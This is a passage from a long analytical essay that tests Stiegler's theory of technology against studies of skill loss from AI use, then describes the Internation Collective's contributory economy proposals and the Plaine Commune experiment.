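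Pasquinelli also has a different account of what machines take from people. A craftsman with a hammer supplies both the force and the skill that guides it. In a factory, coal or water supplies the force, while workers supply information by supervising and correcting the machine. Pasquinelli draws on Romano Alquati, who studied the Olivetti computer factory in the early 1960s and argued that workers' many small decisions pass into the machinery as information and add to its value. In the hospital, a doctor who corrects a draft may likewise be improving a product that the supplier will sell back to her employer. Stiegler would ask what the doctor is forgetting, while Pasquinelli's approach draws attention to who profits from the knowledge she still has.

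Stiegler has defenders on this point. *Proletarianisation isn’t working*, published in *Radical Philosophy* like Bunyard's and Manche's pieces, calls his perspective on automation more nuanced than that of many other critics, and in some ways more radical. He was also right that well-paid people can lose skills to machines, a loss that someone looking only at wages and ownership might miss.

Stiegler uses "proletarianization" so broadly that it is easy to confuse two different harms, losing a skill and losing power over one's work. A radiologist who can no longer read a scan without software may keep her salary, and practice would help her. A platform may halve a courier's fee even though he rides as well as ever, and he needs a union or a legal minimum fee to protect him.

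This objection does weaken the case for applying the theory to AI, because a practice of care requires paid time, which trainees can rarely demand. But the idea of artificial organs doesn't require this neglect, since Lotka and Georgescu-Roegen both made ownership central to it. An organologist can follow them by studying contracts, wages and unions as institutions too.

### What finding would count against the theory

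No observation could refute the statement that every technology is both remedy and poison. If a technology seems harmless, a believer can say that the harm hasn't appeared yet, and if it seems purely harmful, it has probably helped somebody. Pharmacologists similarly accept that any drug can do harm at some dose, but instead of testing that, they test whether a particular dose of a particular drug harms a particular group of patients.

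Organology becomes testable in the same way, once someone specifies the device, the skill, the users and the period. Its defenders can still avoid refutation if they adjust their terms afterwards. Suppose the hospital has its trainees write their own notes every week, and they lose the skill anyway. A follower of Stiegler might say that this wasn't real care, because real care would have worked. The claim that care protects skills would then be true by definition.

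Vaccari suspects that Stiegler's discussion of ants is similarly circular. In Stiegler's account, ants lack technics because they lack the tendency that drives technical evolution, but that tendency seems to arise only where technics already exists. The hospital's researchers could avoid the problem by writing down, before they start, what counts as care and how large a loss of skill would count as failure.

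A single AI tool that left its users' skills intact without any organised practice would be an exception. If most tools did this, the theory's warnings about lost knowledge would mostly be wrong, though its defenders could still call the tools pharmaka.

Experiments with chatbots can't settle whether tools and humans came into being together. Finding that AI weakens a skill would also do little to confirm Stiegler's philosophy, because psychologists could predict without it that people get worse at things they stop doing. Comparing hospitals with different routines would be a better test, because his more distinctive claim is that institutions determine whether people lose the skill.

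## Experiments on what people lose and gain by delegating to AI

Researchers can test Stiegler's prediction about lost skills by taking the AI away and seeing what its users can still do. If he was right, people who let AI do a task should later perform worse without it than people who did the task themselves, unless a school or employer makes them keep doing the part they learn from. He also expected losses that no individual would notice. Groups that rely on the same model should produce more similar work, and fewer people should add to shared stores of knowledge.

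Because tests differ, researchers usually report the gap between two groups in standard deviations:

$$d=\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{AI}}-\bar{x}_{\text{no AI}}}{s}$$

The numerator is the difference between the two groups' average scores, and *s* measures how widely individual scores vary. If *d* is 0.3 and the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the AI group scores higher than about 62 per cent of the comparison group.

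### The same model with and without guardrails

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran the best-known test, with nearly a thousand students, in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). According to PsyPost, it took place over four 90-minute mathematics sessions at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Some students practised with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4. Others used a tutor that was built on the same model but gave hints and withheld the answer. A control group had no AI.

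During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised students' marks by 48 per cent and the tutor raised them by 127 per cent. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than the control group, while KQED reports that those who had used the tutor matched it. So the tutor's guardrails prevented the drop in exam scores but didn't raise them. Students who had used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, and Knowledge at Wharton reports that this included the high achievers.

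For organology, the comparison between the two versions matters more than the loss itself. The same model harmed students in one version but did no measurable harm in the other, as one would expect of a pharmakon. If both versions had harmed students, that would have been a reason to keep chatbots out of mathematics practice, and the concept of a pharmakon would have added nothing. Stiegler's warning would have looked misplaced if neither had. However, the tutor also had hints designed by teachers, so better information may explain part of the difference.

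*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) lists six experiments, including the Turkish one, in which researchers steered randomly chosen learners towards working with an AI tool instead of handing it the work. The steering raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations in four of the experiments and made no clear difference in the other two. In one of those two, written advice led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but didn't improve their exam results.

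### Programmers who asked for code and programmers who asked why

Adults often learn a skill only because a job requires it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two small tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group was not reliably faster at the tasks.

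The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The typical programmer without AI had run into three errors while working and had needed to understand them to fix them, while the typical programmer with AI had run into only one. This is a problem for any company that plans to have junior programmers check AI-written code.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the programmers' screens. Four people who had the assistant write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39 per cent. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. Two who had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the code scored 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to work, so the more skilled programmers may just have asked better questions. The study covers only an hour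 of learning, and it measures failure to gain a skill, which concerns the hospital trainee more than the senior doctor.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar pattern among 1,222 people recruited online. In the largest of their three experiments, participants worked through fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then did three more unaided. The AI group solved 71 per cent of these and the control group 77 per cent, a gap of 0.20 standard deviations. An earlier version of the experiment had produced a gap more than twice as large, but its exclusion rules had probably removed more of the weaker participants from the control group than from the AI group. People who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as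 the control group. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group scored 76 per cent and the control group 89 per cent.

Participants had used the AI for only 10 to 15 minutes, and they lost access to it without warning just before the test. Adults don't forget fractions that quickly, so the change was more likely in their willingness to work. Nobody knows whether it lasted until the next day.

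### Doctors with years of experience

Proletarianization in the full sense requires people to lose a skill they already had. The most quoted evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres began using software to detect adenomas in late 2021. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after. The likely range for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31 per cent lower.

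A missed adenoma can be fatal, so this result deserves attention. But the study had no comparison group that continued without the software, and something else may have changed when the centres introduced it. According to Scimex, the researchers themselves stress the limits of an observational design. The study also ran only from September 2021 to March 2022, a short time in which to lose a skill built up over years. Perhaps the doctors had got used to the software pointing things out and searched less carefully without it, a habit that might reverse within weeks. There is also contrary evidence. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's results a "reassuring signal".

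Experience may protect people in some jobs. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. This fits the earlier advice that the hospital watch its trainees most closely.

In an interview, Avvenire's *Alombert* (2026), Alombert makes the much broader claim that some areas of the brain stay inactive when people use generative AI, and that users lose their abilities. People who say this often rely on *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), in which Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. Connections between brain areas were weakest in the ChatGPT group. Only 18 people came back for a final session in which they changed conditions, which is too few to establish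 a lasting effect. Low activity during a task is also a poor sign of lost ability, since someone who calls a friend from her contact list hardly uses her memory but may still know the number.

### Trials in which students learned more

An ordinary chatbot doesn't always harm learning. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. The half who could use ChatGPT scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards. A week later the advantage was 0.21, though chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time. Cheating may explain some of the first result, which falls to 0.15 when students who admitted breaking the test's rules are excluded.

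The 14 other studies that Contractor and Reyes compiled also favoured AI on average, by 0.19 standard deviations, which is large for education, where the median trial produces an effect of about 0.10. But how students used the chatbot seems to have mattered here too. A few had it do the work for them. Graders scored those students' essays 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's, but the advantage was gone a week later, when they had to write without AI.

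Since these students had no guardrails, a simple version of organology would have predicted a loss. A follower of Stiegler could reply that the session was a kind of care, because students knew a test was coming and earned lottery tickets for correct answers. Shen and Tamkin, by contrast, paid a flat fee and asked people to finish as fast as possible, and Liu and colleagues told participants that their pay didn't depend on their answers. The pattern is suggestive, and a school could use it. But it proves little, because the three studies differ in many other ways and this definition of care was chosen after the results were known.

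Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, tested something closer to what Stiegler meant. They invited lecturers in subjects such as statistics and finance to design AI tools for their own courses, then randomly assigned classes to start using the tools immediately or a term later. They compared how each group's exam results changed from earlier years. The trial covered 7,200 students over three semesters. On exams without AI, the tools raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations when each class counted equally and 0.32 when each student did. Both estimates are imprecise enough that the true effect could be close to zero or twice as large.

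Some lecturers built coaches that answered questions with questions, and others had students interview simulated managers. Most required students to attempt a problem before they got any answer. A few read the chat logs to see where students were stuck. This took continuing work, and one lecturer changed the chatbot's instructions several times because it kept giving the answers away. This is a better example of care than a guardrail that a company installs, because the people responsible for the students watched what the tool did and changed it. The trial can't show which designs worked, though, and a lecturer who has just rebuilt part of a course may also teach it with more energy.

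Most students use AI without any such arrangement. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, and concludes that generative AI reduced the time students spent on problems and how much they learned. The study did not randomly assign students to use AI. It relies instead on differences in how easily a chatbot could do a problem and in whether students were supervised, so it is weaker evidence of cause than a randomized trial, but it covers a far longer period.

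### Whether people's work becomes more alike

A group can lose variety even if each member's work improves. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked people to write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas more highly, but those stories were more alike. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) also found a loss of variety in *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming*. When people proposed toys made from a brick and a fan, nine of those who used ChatGPT independently named theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

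Contractor and Reyes found no such effect. Detection software flagged far more AI-written text in the essays of students who could use ChatGPT, yet those essays were no more alike than the others. They suggest that an open-ended question leaves room for many answers. That explanation is doubtful, since short stories are open-ended too. Everyone had the same introductory text and the same few questions, so perhaps the essays were already too similar for AI to make them much more alike.

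In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) identified a likely cause of the uniformity. People wrote argumentative essays alone, with the original GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Only InstructGPT made the essays more alike. This supports the earlier suspicion that uniformity comes partly from developers' choices and not from probability as such. The sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, so the added similarity came from the model's text, at least in one sitting. Testing Alombert's fear that people will lose their own ways of expressing themselves would require a study that follows the same writers for years.

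### Question-and-answer sites and Wikipedia

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared it with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was not yet much help. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about a quarter relative to these sites. Experienced users cut back about as much as beginners, and the average post's ratings didn't change, so the decline wasn't limited to bad questions.

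A programmer who asks a chatbot instead of posting on a public forum may well get a quicker answer. But other people lose something that a test of the programmer's skills would not detect. The next person with the same problem can't find the exchange by searching, and developers of later models lose new human text that they need to guard against model collapse.

In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) also found a decline at Stack Overflow, but none in Reddit communities that discuss the same technologies. They suggest that Reddit's stronger social ties protected it. If so, the same tool damaged one institution and spared another because of how each was organised, which fits Stiegler's view well. But people may also go to Reddit for opinions and company, which are harder for a chatbot to replace than code, and Stack Overflow had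 been losing activity before ChatGPT appeared.

The evidence on Wikipedia is mixed. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) found no fall in readers, edits or editors across twelve language editions, although readership grew less in languages where ChatGPT was available. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) compared individual articles and found that, among new and popular ones, those covering what ChatGPT could already explain lost more readers and edits than the rest. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that page views by people were about 8 per cent lower than a year before, and it partly blamed AI answers. Since Wikipedia recruits its editors from its readers, a shortage of editors could follow some years later. The evidence for Krzykawski's idea that AI interrupts the circulation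 of language is therefore good at Stack Overflow but still preliminary at Wikipedia.

### Whether practice explains as much

Earlier psychological research on practice explains most of the results for individuals, including the Turkish students' exam performance, the benefit of hints and the programmers' trouble with faulty code. Struggling with a problem for a while helps people remember the solution, and those who hand a task to a device often do worse when the device is gone. Liu and colleagues, like Shen and Tamkin, explain their findings in these terms. So the experiments don't favour organology over this psychological account, which is also simpler.

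Organology would have an advantage if institutions had an effect that practice couldn't explain. Li and colleagues found that exam scores rose without a detectable change in attendance, homework or the other signs of engagement they could measure. Practice could still explain the higher scores, because these measures missed most of the studying that students do outside class, and the students may have practised better without practising longer.

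Stiegler's claim that tools change what people want departs further from the ordinary account. Liu and colleagues found that people who had used AI were more likely to skip problems once they no longer had access to it, though the difference was not statistically significant in their largest experiment. They suggest that after a machine has finished tasks in seconds, doing them unaided feels harder than it used to. This is close to Stiegler's idea, though they reach it through the ordinary psychology of adaptation.

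No theory of individual practice can explain the decline of Stack Overflow, but an economist could easily explain it, because people use a public service less when a convenient substitute appears. Organology treats programmers' weaker debugging and the website's declining use as parts of one process. This is a good reason to study them together, but no experiment has yet shown that one makes the other worse.

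A trial could separate the theories by having every class start with the same AI tutor and do the same amount of practice, but letting teachers revise the tutor in only half the classes. Li and colleagues credit their results to the lecturers' control over the tools, but their comparison classes got no new tool, so they can't tell whether the control mattered. If students did better where teachers could revise the tutor, the amount of practice couldn't explain the difference, and organology would have predicted it. If they did no better, the hospital could protect its trainees by making them write their own notes, no matter who had designed the routine.

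## The Internation collective's proposals for work, research and technology

People who use AI can keep a skill by practising it, but practice takes time, and few employers have a reason to pay for that time. In the last two years of his life, Stiegler worked with the Internation Collective on a plan to fund it. They wanted a *contributory economy*, which would pay people for developing and sharing knowledge as well as for doing a job. They addressed the plan to the United Nations because they thought the loss of knowledge was also the deepest cause of the climate crisis.

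### From an art gallery to the United Nations

The collective first met on 22 September 2018 at the Serpentine Galleries in London, whose director, Hans Ulrich Obrist, had suggested a debate on the future of work. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had warned earlier that month that countries were doing far too little about climate change. He repeated the warning at Davos in January 2019, where Greta Thunberg was also present.

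Stiegler and Obrist (2019), in their *Letter to António Guterres*, replied that the lack of political will people usually blame is a symptom, and that governments and companies don't understand what is happening to them. Stiegler, Vignola and Azar, in *General Introduction*, grant that conflicts of interest matter too, but they mostly blame economic models that ignore entropy and so leave out what production uses up. This diagnosis is doubtful, because economists have used ordinary models to recommend pollution taxes for decades. When a government ignores that advice, the reason is probably more a lack of political will than a lack of theory.

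The letter asked the UN to invite towns and regions around the world to bid for a place in a programme of local experiments. It also asked for an event at the Palais des Nations in Geneva on 10 January 2020, the centenary of the League of Nations.

The collective had 52 members according to the letter, and 60 according to the Internation Collective's *Elements of a Response to António Guterres and Greta Thunberg* (2020). They included scientists, lawyers, artists and doctors. About two dozen of them wrote a book over sixteen months. Small teams wrote nine of its ten chapters. The writers included Berry, Longo, Alombert, Krzykawski, Baranzoni, Moore and Ross. The French edition, *Bifurquer*, appeared on 10 June 2020, according to the publication record for Moore, Mylonas and colleagues' chapter *La Désintoxication planétaire et la neurobiologie de l’effondrement écologique* (2020). Ross translated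 the book into English as *Bifurcate ‘There Is No Alternative’* (Stiegler, 2021).

The anthropologist Marcel Mauss proposed the word *internation* in 1920. Mauss, a socialist, disagreed both with nationalists, who wanted to close nations off, and with fellow socialists who hoped to dissolve them. An internation would let nations cooperate while staying different. According to a biographical page on Stiegler from the festival transmediale, Ars Industrialis took up the idea in May 2017. The collective applied it to towns and regions as well as nations.

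In mathematics, a *bifurcation* is a point at which a small change makes a system switch to a different kind of behaviour. The collective uses the word for any new direction that nobody could have calculated from what came before, such as a craftsman's departure from the usual method. The title turns round the old slogan that there is no alternative to the free market, since the writers think there is no alternative to changing course. (The book's cover shows a diagram of mathematical bifurcations, which someone did have to calculate.)

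### From disappearing jobs to local experiments

Stiegler and his co-writers begin their argument for the contributory economy by saying that the machines of the nineteenth century and the factory methods of the twentieth created jobs, whereas algorithms destroy far more than they create. Companies used to share some of their productivity gains as wages, which workers spent on the companies' products. If employment keeps falling, too few people will have wages to spend.

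The employment data of 2026 don't show this so far. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found a narrower effect. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. AI may not be the only cause of this gap, but if it is the main one, it has harmed beginners first, and they most need a job to learn a trade. This supports Stiegler's worry about lost knowledge more than his prediction about the number of jobs.

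The second step in the collective's argument is that employment was already destroying knowledge. The collective distinguishes *work*, in which people use what they know and add to it, from *employment*, in which they sell their time and follow a procedure. A machine can take over a job because someone has already reduced it to standard steps, so the knowledge disappears before the job does. This argument is too sweeping, since many people learn most of their trade in paid jobs, as the hospital trainee does when she learns to summarise a case because the hospital employs her to do it.

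The collective also claims that work, as it defines the term, cannot be automated, though Alombert and Krzykawski write more cautiously in the book's lexicon that it "can hardly be automated". Even the weaker claim looks doubtful now that AI systems have written gold-medal proofs at the mathematical olympiad. However, the proposals don't depend on either claim. A doctor needs to be able to judge a case even if a machine can too, because otherwise she can't tell when the machine is wrong.

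The third step is that society should use the time and money that automation saves to pay people to develop knowledge their communities need. If automation saves less than the collective expects, there will be less money for this, so the first step matters even to someone who cares only about skills.

The collective then argues that such knowledge is mostly local. For example, it says, nobody would invest in hydroelectric power in a desert, but solar power might do well there. This argument is more convincing for energy or cooking than for medicine, since an antibiotic works much the same way everywhere. The collective answers that any knowledge can spread, but people have to cultivate it in a particular place. It concludes that no central office could design the new economy, so different places should try different versions and share their results.

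### An income between jobs

*Contributory income* is a proposal to pay people for time spent acquiring and sharing knowledge. It is modelled on the French scheme for performing-arts workers, who draw an allowance between short contracts. As Stiegler and his co-writers describe the scheme, people must do at least 507 hours of paid work to stay in it, which is about fourteen and a half weeks at 35 hours a week. In effect, the allowance lets a musician practise and prepare new pieces when nobody is paying her to perform.

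The collective wanted to try this in car mechanics, among other fields. For example, a mechanic could draw contributory income while she spent several months learning with neighbours and a university engineer to convert old petrol cars to electric ones. The collective calls this kind of learning, in which people gain practical and collective ability through shared work, *capacitation*, after the economist Amartya Sen's notion of capability. To renew her income, the mechanic would have to apply her new skills in a temporary paid job with an approved employer.

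A basic income, by contrast, would go to everyone, whether or not they learned or worked. The collective says it could exist alongside contributory income. Contributory income couldn't replace ordinary welfare, because someone too ill to take part in a project would get nothing from it.

Each territory would have a management institute to decide which activities qualified, approve employers and pay the income. Local residents, businesses and public bodies would negotiate the rules and the amount of the income. The collective also wants public servants to certify contributions and a hard-to-forge database to record them.

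This gives the institute a lot of power over which knowledge counts. It would have to decide, for example, whether a group studying herbal cures was doing research or spreading nonsense. Local representatives might favour their friends, or turn down a project because it criticised the council. The rule about paid jobs provides some check, because an employer also has to find the knowledge useful. But the rule could exclude people whom the collective particularly wants to reward. One of the collective's main examples of undervalued knowledge is what a mother knows about raising a child among touchscreens, and nobody is likely to hire her for that. She might find a temporary job in a nursery, but then the nursery would value her knowledge according to its own needs.

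The money would come from a shared national investment and from funds that the local institutes managed. Stiegler and his co-writers give no sums, although they complain that debates about the amount of a basic income are endless. Paying 1,000 people 1,000 euros a month would cost 12 million euros a year, which a government could fund as an experiment. Paying a million people would cost 12 billion, before administrative costs. If the savings from automation went mainly to foreign software companies, France would also first have to find a way to tax them.

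### Research with the people it concerns

In *contributory research*, academics and the people affected by a problem study it together and try out solutions as they go. Stiegler told the office of Vincent Peillon, then the French education minister, that researchers should study how computers affected learning before schools handed them out. The office replied that neither the minister nor the teachers had time to wait, because smartphones were already in the classrooms. So Stiegler proposed doing the research in the schools, as contributory research. For instance, philosophers of mathematics could examine how computer calculation changes mathematics, while teachers and their classes worked on how to teach it. The Conseil National du Numérique, a body that advises the French government on digital technology, adopted the idea in 2014.

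Researchers would begin by asking what people in a town already know how to do and what the town lacks. Residents and researchers would then form groups around particular problems. Once a group had learned something useful, it would work out which jobs could use that knowledge and ask the management institute for approval. Stiegler and his co-writers compare the method to Alcoholics Anonymous, whose members help one another recover.

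The method partly resembles the one used in the trial by Li and colleagues, but the lecturers who designed the AI tools in that trial were paid specialists. Residents may need much more help, and it is harder to tell whether a neighbourhood has learned something than whether a class has.

### Counting what companies use up

The collective also wants new accounting rules, because a company's accounts show what it earns from a new machine but not what its workers forget. It calls for binding standards that penalise entropy in the book's April 2020 foreword. Elsewhere, Stiegler and his co-writers propose that residents help choose local indicators of knowledge, and that governments record the results in a *satellite account*, a set of figures kept beside the national accounts. European accounting rules already allow such accounts.

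To penalise entropy, however, one has to be able to measure it. In information theory, Claude Shannon's measure is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where *pᵢ* is the share of cases of type *i*. Suppose a town has four bakers. If they all use the same recipe, *H* is zero, and if each uses a different one, *H* is 2 bits. By this measure, a town that standardises its bread *lowers* its entropy, whereas the collective says that standardisation raises entropy. The figure would also be 2 bits if all four loaves were inedible, so it tells us nothing about whether the bakers know their trade.

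Alombert and Krzykawski point out that Shannon's entropy and the physicists' entropy describe completely different processes. Stiegler's broad sense of the word, which covers any loss of order or diversity, may be enough for philosophy, but a company can't pay a penalty on a quantity that nobody can calculate. A government could get much of what the collective wants without using the concept of entropy, by separately measuring carbon emissions, the loss of species, and how well trainees do without their software.

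### Linking the local trials

The residents would also need a way to discuss their results. Today's social networks link individuals according to their data. The collective proposes networks that link groups instead, so that the members of each group can annotate a text, compare their notes, and argue with groups that read it differently. IRI has built some software of this kind. People could use such a network to see where they disagree, though those with more free time would probably do most of the annotating.

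The internation would connect these places. The Internation Collective's *Towards the Internation* defines an internation as an agreement between localities to invent and try out a new economic model together. The internation would support and evaluate local trials, and pass on what worked. The collective wanted it to start as a scientific institution, partly inspired by Albert Einstein's 1922 essay "The International of Science".

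It is unclear how these trials could influence companies that operate everywhere. Stiegler and his co-writers argue that the largest platforms can get around local and even national law. A town council can choose the software its schools buy or refuse to put a company's sensors on its lampposts, but it can't change how a company trains its language model, and residents can still use the model on their phones. Many councils buying together would have more influence over suppliers, which is a good argument for a network. Binding accounting rules could do more, but they would need support from governments that the collective says don't yet understand the problem.

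### After Geneva

The collective presented its work on 10 January 2020, as planned. The event took place at the Geneva Press Club instead of the Palais des Nations, according to the Internation Collective's *International, Internation, Nations, Transitions* (2020). The day included a morning session with young climate activists and an afternoon discussion of what a UN call for local experiments should contain. When the pandemic arrived a few weeks later, the collective took it as further evidence that the world economy was dangerously fragile.

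In *Mécréance and the exhaustion of certainty*, Moore recalls that Stiegler saw the book, which Moore helped write, as a blueprint for rebuilding a civilization. Stiegler died about two months after the French edition came out. Bishop and Ross report in *Technics, Time and the Internation* that Bishop and Stiegler had been planning a special issue of *Theory, Culture & Society* on the collective. The English edition of the book is free to read online, and a Colombian journal published part of it in Spanish as *Bifurcar. “No hay alternativa”* (Stiegler, 2023).

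The proposals drew on an experiment already under way in Seine-Saint-Denis, north of Paris. When the book appeared, nobody there had yet received a contributory income, because French law required the experiment to be registered first. In the meantime, the organisers were simulating the payments.

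## The contributory economy experiment in Plaine Commune

Plaine Commune is a group of nine towns just north of Paris, including Saint-Denis, Saint-Ouen and La Courneuve. In an interview with Solidarum, a French publication about social projects, Stiegler said that people consider the area very disadvantaged. He was trying to turn it into a *contributory learning territory*, where residents, researchers and local organisations would develop useful knowledge together and people would eventually receive an income for doing so. He said he couldn't define such a territory precisely or once and for all. This is reasonable while people are still inventing it, but it makes it harder to judge afterwards whether they succeeded.

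### A commission from three ministers

The experiment is older than the Internation Collective. According to IRI (2017), the French ministers for industry, research and state reform wrote to Patrick Braouezec, the president of Plaine Commune, on 5 May 2016, asking him to set up a pilot with IRI and a local research centre for the social sciences. The industry minister at the time was Emmanuel Macron.

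That September, Stiegler and Braouezec presented the plan at the Fête de l'Humanité, the annual festival of France's communist newspaper. As Ferreira reported in *For a "disruption, European style"* (2016), they promised that an experiment based on open source and contributory income would begin very soon.

IRI also interviewed people in Plaine Commune about what the area had and what it lacked. According to the notes in IRI (2016), 9,000 people worked in 800 cooperatives, associations and similar organisations, but local companies didn't hire local people. In one project, people on minimum-income benefits made bouquets out of bottles for Plaine Commune's meeting rooms. The stated aim was to make something useful, not just to keep people busy. Not everyone would agree that the bouquets were useful, and a contributory economy would have to settle many such disagreements before it could pay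 anyone.

The government's support was limited from the start, as the research ministry's funding was temporary (IRI, 2018). In May 2017, IRI's *Appel à candidatures doctorales transdisciplinaires* (2017) invited doctoral students from every discipline to apply for funded theses on the project. According to IRI's *Rapport d’activités 2017/2018* (2019), the students were mainly supposed to help develop a contributory income, temporary jobs in which people would use what they had learned, and indicators of the project's effects.

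### From interviews to certified knowledge

IRI carries out contributory research in four steps, beginning with a *field inquiry* to find local problems worth working on. Sometimes local people bring the problem. In other cases the researchers propose a diagnosis, because IRI thinks residents may need some theory to understand what is happening to them.

The next step is a *capacitation workshop*. One or two committed local people help IRI plan it, work out what kinds of knowledge it needs, and recruit others. IRI's examples are a clinic for families worried about screens, shared kitchens, and a project in which young people redesign their neighbourhood in the video game Luanti.

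Once a workshop has made enough progress, the group writes a *scenario* for how people could alternate between supported learning and using their knowledge in the economy. A local body then agrees on indicators of knowledge, and the group adopts the scenario only after checking it against these indicators. IRI calls this last step *certification*. An earlier version of the method (IRI, 2020) ended instead with a label and a translation into accounts.

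The first two steps organise the research, and the last two would make a workshop part of an economy. In describing the method, IRI gives examples of workshops but none of a scenario that a local body has certified.

The method also has a weakness. If researchers teach residents that digital technology has disrupted their lives and then ask them to describe their problems, the residents are likely to describe a disruption. Someone who hasn't taken part in the workshops should therefore check the diagnosis.

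### A clinic for families and their screens

The clinic began in 2017, after Marie-Claude Bossière, a child psychiatrist in Seine-Saint-Denis, asked IRI to help her develop a treatment for small children who spent too much time in front of screens. It meets at the Pierre-Sémard centre in Saint-Denis, a public health centre for mothers and young children. Parents, the centre's staff and IRI's researchers take part, and Bossière directs the research with Maël Montévil. In 2025, they held 14 workshops and six seminars.

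The clinic borrows from mutual-aid groups and tries not to treat parents as psychiatric patients. IRI says simply telling parents to turn the screen off doesn't change what they do, so the parents work out new habits together, with help from people who know about child development. This is the clearest example in Plaine Commune of what Stiegler meant by care. IRI now wants to use the same method with people whose work AI has changed.

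The evidence that screens harm small children is less conclusive than IRI suggests. IRI cites ELFE, a French study in which children with more screen time at age two had more trouble with sleep, learning and attention at three and at five and a half. But IRI also says that heavy screen use is worse in poor families and among lone mothers, so poverty or a parent's exhaustion could partly cause both the screen time and the later problems. Parents still have good reason to be careful, but they can't infer from the correlation how much a child would gain from watching less.

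Since July 2025, a government order has forbidden nurseries and other childcare services to put children under three in front of a screen. IRI thinks this vindicates the clinic. The order supports the clinic's concern about screens but not its method, because a ban is the kind of instruction that IRI considers useless with parents.

IRI mostly describes the clinic's output as seminars, films and writing. It would be more useful to know whether the children watched less or learned to talk sooner.

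### Training 89 parents and professionals

In 2022, IRI and the town of Saint-Denis turned the clinic's approach into a course called *Raisonnons nos écrans*, roughly "let's be sensible about our screens". The French government's office against drugs and addiction paid for it until June 2025. Each group met nine times. A typical session included a talk, a discussion and some role-play about the participants' own relationship with screens. The course covered child development, the methods companies use to hold people's attention, and Stiegler's idea of the pharmakon.

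Six groups completed the course, with 55 professionals who work with small children and 34 parents. Beforehand, 65 per cent of the professionals and 80 per cent of the families said they didn't know enough to deal with the issue. Afterwards, 90 per cent of all participants said they felt sufficiently equipped. Participants also reported less screen time and more consistent rules at home, and professionals said they raised the subject more systematically in consultations.

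If everyone answered, about 71 per cent of the whole group felt they knew too little at the start. The change is large, but IRI both ran the course and published the results, and there was no comparison group. The parents had volunteered, so they may have been ready to change anyway. After nine sessions with friendly organisers, they were also likely to rate the course favourably. Parents who felt equipped may not have been, just as the Turkish students overestimated what they had learned with AI.

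The association *En Veille* ("on watch") is a more encouraging result. Parents from the course helped found it in May 2024, and it continued after the government's funding for the course ended. Its members run workshops and parents' cafés, and it plans to work in schools, libraries and nurseries in French, Arabic and English. Their continued involvement suggests that they find the work worthwhile, but it doesn't show that other families' children benefit.

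A better test is now in preparation. Local doctors, the Delafontaine hospital and the town of Saint-Denis are planning a study called EPURE, with IRI and En Veille as partners. Families with a child under three who spends too much time with screens will watch a video and then attend two small workshops led by trained parents. The plan is to include 290 families in two groups. If one group of *n* families waited while another of the same size took part, the smallest difference the study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting would be

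$$d=(1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

where *d* is again measured in standard deviations and 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance. With 145 families in each group, *d* is about 0.33. So the study could detect a moderate effect on screen time but would probably miss a small one. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because families in the same workshop influence one another. IRI and En Veille have also helped to design the programme and the questionnaire, so someone else should analyse the answers.

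### A local currency called the éco

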